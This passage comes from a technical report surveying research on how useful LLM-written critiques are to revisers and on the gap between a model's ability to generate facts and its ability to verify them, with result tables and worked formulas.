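| Qwen3 reviser, 8B to 32B | same critique | +1.00 | +0.31 |
| Llama reviser, 8B to 70B | same critique | +1.09 | +0.32 |

Enlarging the reviser helped two to three times as much as enlarging the critic. Kim and colleagues conclude that better critiques aren't reliably more useful to a given reviser. However, the larger critic led to a slightly better draft in all five of their comparisons. Its critiques were also only slightly better, by a third of a point at most, so one wouldn't expect them to improve the drafts much.

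The results for larger revisers don't show how much the critiques contributed, because Kim and colleagues ran their no-critique control only with Qwen3-8B. A larger model that rewrites a small model's draft will probably improve it even without a critique. The larger revisers did follow the critiques much more closely, which suggests that the critiques contributed something.

An example from Kim and colleagues shows how a higher-quality critique can be less useful. The task was to write a martial-arts story in which calligraphy shapes the plot. Qwen3-8B's critique asked for several changes, including a former rival and a stronger role for the mentor, and the reviser made most of them. Qwen3-32B's critique scored higher for quality (9.0 compared with 8.3). It asked for a redesign that would tie together the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax and the ending. The same reviser added a few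 symbols and one subtler exchange of dialogue but didn't connect the rival to the climax. The revisions scored 8.75 for following Qwen3-8B's critique and 3.5 for following Qwen3-32B's. Kim and colleagues picked this example because it fits the pattern, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Correct critiques that change nothing

A reviser may also fail to follow a critique that it is able to follow. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang and colleagues found that the pipeline's dedicated reviewer raised fewer false alarms than the discussing peers, but its useful critiques changed the next answer only a third of the time. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the pipeline still submitted the old one.

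Changing the answer isn't enough, of course, since the new answer can be wrong too. The share of useful critiques that lead to a right answer is:

repair rate = share that change the answer × share of those changes that are right

This is 33.6% × 15% = 5.1% for the pipeline and 93.5% × 31% = 28.6% for the discussion. The discussion was better at both steps, and it solved 89.2% of the 4,181 competition problems, compared with 85.2% for the pipeline. Both used copies of gpt-oss-120b in every role.

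The rules explain part of the difference in the first step. The discussion needs every peer's approval, so an objection is hard to ignore, whereas the solver in the pipeline can read an objection and ignore it. Being able to do so helps when the objection is wrong. In such cases, the pipeline kept its right answer 92% of the time, compared with 71% for the discussion.

Yang and colleagues tried two ways of getting the pipeline to use its critiques. First, they required the solver to acknowledge each critique. The share of useful critiques that changed the answer fell to 17.5%, and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%. The solver could apparently satisfy the requirement by mentioning the critique and then keeping its answer. Next, they put the critique directly into the text the solver was working from, which raised the share of problems solved to 86.3%, higher than in the original pipeline.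 They see this as support for their view that presenting critiques more directly helps models act on them. But only 22.7% of useful critiques changed the answer, a larger share than with the acknowledgment rule but a smaller one than in the original pipeline.

A smaller test with another model, Gemma 3 27B, also weakens the link between using critiques and solving problems. The discussion again acted on more of the useful critiques (74%, compared with 9% for the pipeline), but this time the pipeline solved more problems (65.6%, compared with 58.7%). Perhaps the weaker peers led each other to drop too many correct answers. Neither the reviewer's precision nor how often the solver acts on critiques predicts which arrangement will solve more problems.

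### Removing one quality at a time

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, deliberately damaged good critiques to test which qualities of a critique matter. People with experience in fields such as filmmaking had written the original critiques while checking a model's detailed captions for short videos. After each critique, a model rewrote the caption using it, and the expert revised the critique until the new caption was right, so each finished critique had already worked with at least one model.

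The team then used language models to damage these critiques in one of three ways, and trained a video model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on each version. They tested the trained models on writing captions, telling the corrected caption from the original, and writing critiques. The two writing tasks are scored with BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with the expert version, on a scale from 0 to 100. For telling captions apart, chance is 50%.

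| Critiques in the training data | Example | Writing captions | Telling captions apart | Writing critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The man is wearing black, not white | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Not constructive | The man is not wearing white | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | Clothes not mentioned | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | The man is wearing blue, not white | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |

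Inaccuracy did the most harm on all three tasks. Leaving out the fix did the least, but it still lowered the caption score by about a quarter. Cen and colleagues estimate that 47% of the summary critiques in OpenAI's 2022 data leave out the fix, which may be one reason those critiques improved revisions so little.

The order of the three faults is less certain than it looks in the table, because the faults overlap. If a critique made only one point, the instructions for the incomplete version were to replace that point with a statement that the caption was accurate. That statement is false, so some of the incomplete critiques were also inaccurate. Some of the non-constructive ones had the same problem.

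The experiment also measures how well a model learns from damaged critiques, which may differ from how well a reviser can use them. A reviser that reads "the man is not wearing white" can look at the video again and perhaps see that he is wearing black, but one that reads that he is wearing blue may copy the mistake.

### Training a critic on revision success

The obvious way to train a useful critic is to reward it whenever the revised answer is correct. *Critique-RL* tested whether this also teaches the critic to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, by training small Qwen2.5 critics on math problems while keeping the reviser fixed.

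Rewarding the critics when the revised answer was correct made them too cautious. The reviser spoiled fewer correct answers but hardly got better at repairing incorrect ones. The researchers then tried a reward of 1 for repairing an incorrect answer and 0.2 for keeping a correct answer correct. This made the critics too aggressive, and the reviser repaired more incorrect answers but did not spoil fewer correct ones. With either reward, the critics got better at judging one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

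On GSM8K, the smaller model's first answer was right 66% of the time. If the reviser leaves approved answers unchanged, a critic that approves everything gets the first reward in 66% of cases without finding any errors.

The researchers compared two earlier methods that reward only the revision with their own two-stage method, which rewards correct verdicts in the first stage and both verdicts and revisions in the second. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter models on the MATH set, where 36.9% of first answers were right.

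| Training of the critic | Correct verdicts | Right answers after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example critiques | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Then rewarding revisions only (Retroformer) | 65.1% | 44.5% |
| Then rewarding revisions only (CTRL) | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Then rewarding verdicts only | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Then both stages | 82.8% | 48.6% |

Across three math sets and two model sizes, rewarding only revisions changed verdict accuracy by between −3.5 and +4.0 points, while the two-stage method raised it by 8 to 18 points. Rewarding revision success alone therefore teaches a critic very little about telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and it can even undo what the critic has learned. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, verdict accuracy was 62.0% before any reinforcement learning and 68.2% after the first stage, but fell to 61.6% when the second stage didn't include a reward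 for verdicts.

Learning to discriminate did help with revision. Rewarding critics only for their verdicts improved the revised answers almost as much as the better of the two revision-only methods. The benefit may go beyond identifying which answers to leave alone. When an outside check supplied the verdicts and the critics only gave advice, 53.3% of the answers were correct after revision with the two-stage critic, compared with 50.2% with CTRL's critic.

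### The critique or the pair

A critique's usefulness clearly depends partly on the critique itself. A false correction, or a critique written about a different draft, is unlikely to help any reviser. It is less clear how far a critique that helps one reviser will help another.

Kim and colleagues tested this by training three critics from the same starting model, each to help a different reviser. A judge model set the reward based on whether the critique identified a real weakness in the draft, whether the reviser followed the critique, and whether that aspect of the draft improved in the revision. All three critics then helped Qwen3-8B revise its drafts, and Qwen3-8B trained on the revisions that were better than the originals. The table shows how much Qwen3-8B's writing score rose with each critic, and the result with the untrained gpt-oss-120B as critic.

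| Critic | Gain for Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|
| Trained to help Qwen3-8B | 3.63 |
| Trained to help Qwen3-4B | 2.75 |
| Trained to help Llama-3.2-3B | 2.29 |
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained | 3.08 |

The critics trained for other revisers achieved 76% and 63% of the matching critic's gain. These figures may overstate how well the skill transfers, since Qwen3-8B might also have improved by training on revisions it made without a critique. Both mismatched critics did worse than gpt-oss-120B, which was not trained for any particular reviser, while the matching critic outperformed it despite being a fraction of its size.

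How much a critique helps also depends on which model wrote the draft. In *Critique-RL*, a 7-billion-parameter critic raised the accuracy of a reviser of the same size on MATH from 45.7% to 58.4%, a net repair of 23% of its errors. With a 72-billion-parameter reviser, accuracy on a 500-problem version of MATH rose only from 79.1% to 80.3%, a net repair of 6%. Kim and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, but their larger revisers were improving a small model's drafts, while the 72-billion-parameter model was revising its own. A much smaller critic can probably do little to help it fix the errors that remain.

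How useful a critique is therefore depends on the critic, the reviser and the drafts they work on. A critique needs to be accurate whichever reviser uses it, but its accuracy doesn't determine how much the next draft improves. A developer choosing a critic should test it with the reviser that will use it, on that reviser's own drafts, and compare the results with what the reviser can do without a critique. Critics meant for human readers should likewise be tested with people, because a critique that helps a model rewrite an answer may not help a person judge it.

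## Generating facts and checking them: when one runs ahead of the other

Most methods for having models improve their own work assume that checking an answer is easier than producing it. This seems plausible for facts, since someone who can't name the capital of Kazakhstan may still recognize "Astana". But models learn by imitating text, so they may write things they can't judge, like a student who recites a proof but wouldn't notice an error in it.

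There is evidence for both views. Much of the conflict comes from how researchers measure the two abilities.

### Measuring the gap by filtering samples

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the improvement from filtering a model's answers with a verifier, which can be any model that scores answers:

gap = average quality of the answers the verifier keeps − average quality of all the answers

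Suppose a model answers a question ten times and is right four times. It then judges its own answers, accepting three of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. Accuracy is 40% across all ten answers and 60% across the five accepted ones, so the gap is 20 points.

More generally, suppose a share p of the answers are right, and the verifier accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. Then:

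gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / [pa + (1 − p)b]

In the example, a is 3/4 and b is 1/3. The gap is zero if the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often. It is also zero if all the model's answers to a question are wrong, however good the verifier is.

This second case is common with facts. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) had three open-weight models answer about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book, 1,000 times each. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The study then added the right answer to the list and trained a probe to score every answer from the model's internal activity. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had never produced it. Filtering samples would show no gap on these questions. However, the probe learned from labeled answers, so the model itself might not have picked the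 right answer if asked.

### Invented facts and controlled exposure

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compare how accurately a model answers factual questions with how accurately it judges answers that someone else proposes. They study how both accuracies depend on how often the fact appeared in the model's training data. This is almost impossible to measure with real facts, because companies rarely disclose their training data and there is too much of it to search reliably.

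They therefore invented 150 facts, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training data stated each fact in ten differently worded sentences. They trained a smaller model (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of four families: Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama. After every pass through the training data, they asked the model to name the cure and to judge whether statements were true or false. The training data contained no questions of either kind.

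In all eight models, verification improved before generation. For a while, models could verify facts well above chance but produce almost none of them. Generation then caught up, except in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi model, which still had a gap when training ended. The larger models generally closed the gap in fewer passes. The training loss could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so the gap could not be detected from the loss.

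The models' ability to verify facts also lasted longer than their ability to generate them. When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while verification declined gradually and leveled off, at a higher level in the larger models. In another experiment, the researchers changed the answer in every training sentence. The models soon gave the new answers but accepted both the new and the old ones as correct.

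This last result suggests that a model can pass the verification test by recognizing that two names belong together. The false statements may have made this easier, because those that Davidson and colleagues describe pair an invented name with a real one, such as Hoibalbali with malaria. The model therefore never has to choose between two invented cures for the same disease. In these experiments, models can verify a fact before they can generate it, but verification may reflect familiarity more than knowledge of the fact.

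### What model size changes after a correction for guessing

Davidson and colleagues tested whether leading models behave the same way, using public records from 2002 to 2024: closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. Stock prices get the most coverage and lottery numbers the least. The table shows averages over the three sets. The last column, added for this report, corrects verification for guessing.

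| Model | Generation | Verification | Difference | Verification, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 28 | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 33 | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 39 | −22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 18 | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 20 | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 31 | 34% |

Davidson and colleagues conclude that the gap between verification and generation is wider in smaller models. But random guessing would score 50% on verification and almost nothing on generation, so a model that can do neither task can still show a large gap. GPT-5.4 nano has the largest gap, although it produced no right answers and its verdicts were less accurate than chance.

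If a model recognizes a share k of the facts and guesses on the rest, its verification accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus one. For every model except nano, k is within four points of generation accuracy. These averages therefore give no evidence of a gap at any size. The researchers propose a correction for guessing but don't use it in this comparison.

Verification still leads generation on some of the records. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Its verification accuracy was 84%, or 68% after the correction, 18 points above its generation accuracy. This fits the pattern from the invented facts, where verification leads only while the model has seen a fact often enough to recognize it but not often enough to recall it. Because the average gap across all the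 records is near zero, verification must trail generation on some others.

More reasoning barely affected generation. It mainly made the GPT models more likely to accept statements as true. GPT-5.4 mini accepted 91% of true statements, up from 71%, and 57% of false ones, up from 46%.

### The null result on Natural Questions

Song and colleagues found no gap between generating facts and checking them. They tested 21 models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with 128 answers per question. Filtering the answers changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.8 points. Their explanation was that judging a factual answer takes the same knowledge as producing it.

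Davidson and colleagues suggest that the gap between generating and checking these facts closed because the models had seen them often enough. That can't be the whole explanation, because no model answered more than 46% of the questions correctly. Some of the facts may have been too rare for the models to produce or recognize.

The method probably matters too. Song's models judged their own answers, so the wrong answers were ones they already treated as plausible. Google's PaLM-2-L had the same difficulty on TruthfulQA, where it was at chance when judging its own answers but not when judging other models' answers. Filtering also can't help when none of the sampled answers is right.

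The Natural Questions test also used one-word verdicts, which Song and colleagues found unreliable in mathematics. On GSM8K, filtering by one-word verdicts lowered Qwen1.5-14B's accuracy by up to 5.6 points, while filtering after a short written justification raised it by about two points. So the null result on Natural Questions shows that filtering by one-word verdicts doesn't improve factual answers, but models may still be able to recognize facts they can't produce.

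### How the gap grows with compute

Song and colleagues found that, in mathematics, the relative gap grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of pre-training compute. The relative gap divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. In the example with ten answers, it is 20/60, or 33%.

The ordinary gap showed no such trend. When Qwen1.5 models scored their own GSM8K answers from 1 to 10, the gap was 2.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for the 72-billion one. But the larger model began with 75% of its answers right, compared with 50% for the smaller one, so it had fewer errors to remove. Its relative gap was 15%, versus 7% for the smaller model. The relative gap didn't rise at every step in size (it was 5.5% for the 7-billion model), and the increase was inconsistent in chat-trained models. Whether verification improves faster than generation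 therefore depends on whether the improvement is measured in points of accuracy or as the share of errors removed.

Small sudoku puzzles show that a task that is easy to check in principle may not be easy for a model to check. Checking a four-by-four grid only requires looking for repeated digits. Filtering raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy from 9% to 26%, but it did not help the 7-billion-parameter version, and most other models gained little or nothing.

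### Can models produce what they can't judge?

The best-known evidence for the opposite view comes from *The Generative AI Paradox* by West, Lu and colleagues (2023). They hypothesized that if a person and a model are equally good at producing something, the person will be better at understanding it. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets. On ten of them, at least one of the models beat people at generating responses but did worse than people at selecting the correct response from a list.

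The two tasks were scored differently. For generation, paid raters judged whether a response was acceptable, and many different responses could be. For selection, the model had to pick one particular answer, so its score depended heavily on the alternatives. On a summarization set, GPT-4 picked the correct summary 100% of the time when the other options were off-topic and 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. Its ability to write summaries was the same in both cases, so experimenters could make the gap between the generation and selection scores almost any size by changing the alternatives.

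The comparison with people is sounder, because people and models chose from the same options. It shows that these models were worse than people at selecting, but not that they were worse at selecting than at generating.

West and colleagues also asked models about text they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. People answered questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models did. This is better evidence that a model can write something it doesn't fully understand, but it covers only models from 2023.

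### Choosing among one's own answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, put the two abilities on the same footing. They had a model answer each question several times, showed it those answers and asked it to pick the best. They then compared the score of its choice with the score of a random choice from the same list:

difference = score of the chosen answer − score of a random answer

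Jiang and colleagues measure a difference close to Song's gap, with a verifier that keeps only one answer. Across 14 models and four sets of questions, only two of the 55 differences in their table were significantly above zero. They conclude that models are not reliably better at discriminating among their own answers than at generating them.

That conclusion is reasonable for the weaker models. Llama-2-7B chose correctly 20% of the time on a trivia set, compared with 37% for random choice. Ignorance alone can't explain this, since a model that ignored the answers would match random choice.

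Jiang and colleagues' test was probably too weak to detect the gains expected of the stronger models. They treated "no improvement" as the default hypothesis, and a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the default is true. For instance, a gain of 2.2 points on GSM8K was not significant. For Llama-3-70B, they found a gain of 1.1 points on GSM8K, while Song and colleagues found gains of 1.4 to 5.1 points, depending on the verification method. Of the 15 results for the four models that Jiang and colleagues single out among their strongest, 14 were positive. The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do, since in both, strong models from 2024 had a small ability to pick out their better answers.

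The choice of alternatives also affected the results here. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong trivia answers with answers to unrelated questions, selection was much more accurate than generation.

### Combining weak verifiers

Other models can verify a model's answers. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question 100 times and used 33 other models to score the answers. Their system, Weaver, combines the scores.

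They define the gap almost in reverse, as how far the verifier's choices fall short of a perfect selector's, which picks a right answer whenever there is one. A better verifier therefore makes this gap smaller and Song's larger. The table shows both gaps, averaged over four sets of mathematics and exam questions.

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy | Improvement over first answer | Distance to perfect selector |
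|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 0 | 23.5 |
| Checking without other models | 66.9% | −1.5 | 25.0 |
| Most common answer | 72.2% | 3.8 | 19.7 |
| Plain average of ten verifiers | 69.1% | 0.7 | 22.8 |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 19.3 | 4.2 |
| Perfect selector | 91.9% | 23.5 | 0 |

Weaver does much better than a plain average because it gives more weight to reliable verifiers. Suppose half of the answers are right and the verifiers err independently. Verifier A accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, while B and C each accept 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. If A accepts an answer and the other two reject it, a majority vote would reject it. But this happens with 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.4% of right answers and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6% of wrong ones, so the answer is 80% likely to be right.

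Weaver estimates these rates mostly without labeled answers, using how often pairs of verifiers agree. This assumes that verifiers make errors independently, which is probably not quite true of models trained on similar data.

The perfect selector's scores in the last row of the table are also somewhat inflated, because three of the four sets are multiple-choice and a model that answers 100 times will sometimes hit the right option by luck. Still, for most questions the right answer was among the 100, and Llama's own checking did not find it.

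### A verifier's score is not a critique

In all of these selection tests, the verifier returned a verdict, a score or a choice. Some of the models wrote a short justification first, but nobody graded it. A verifier can therefore match a perfect selector without identifying any flaws.

A verdict on a factual claim may differ greatly from a critique of it. Suppose a model rejects the statement that penicillin cures Blue Striped Axzazari. A useful critique would add that the cure is Hoibalbali, which the model would have to generate. While its verification is ahead of its generation, the model could reject the statement but not correct it. Critiques of factual errors should then improve along with generation, some time after verdicts do. Davidson and colleagues didn't test this, but they could by asking their models to correct the false statements.

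In Sudoku, by contrast, a critic can point out two 3s in the same row without being able to solve the puzzle, so a model could be better at critiquing solutions than at generating them.

A positive generation-verification gap is not evidence against the claim that critique lags behind generation, because the model may be unable to say why it prefers the answers it keeps. Jiang's near-zero result does not support the claim either, since a model that ranks whole answers poorly might still correctly describe a flaw in one of them. Testing the claim requires scoring the critiques themselves, as OpenAI's 2022 team did when it measured its three gaps.
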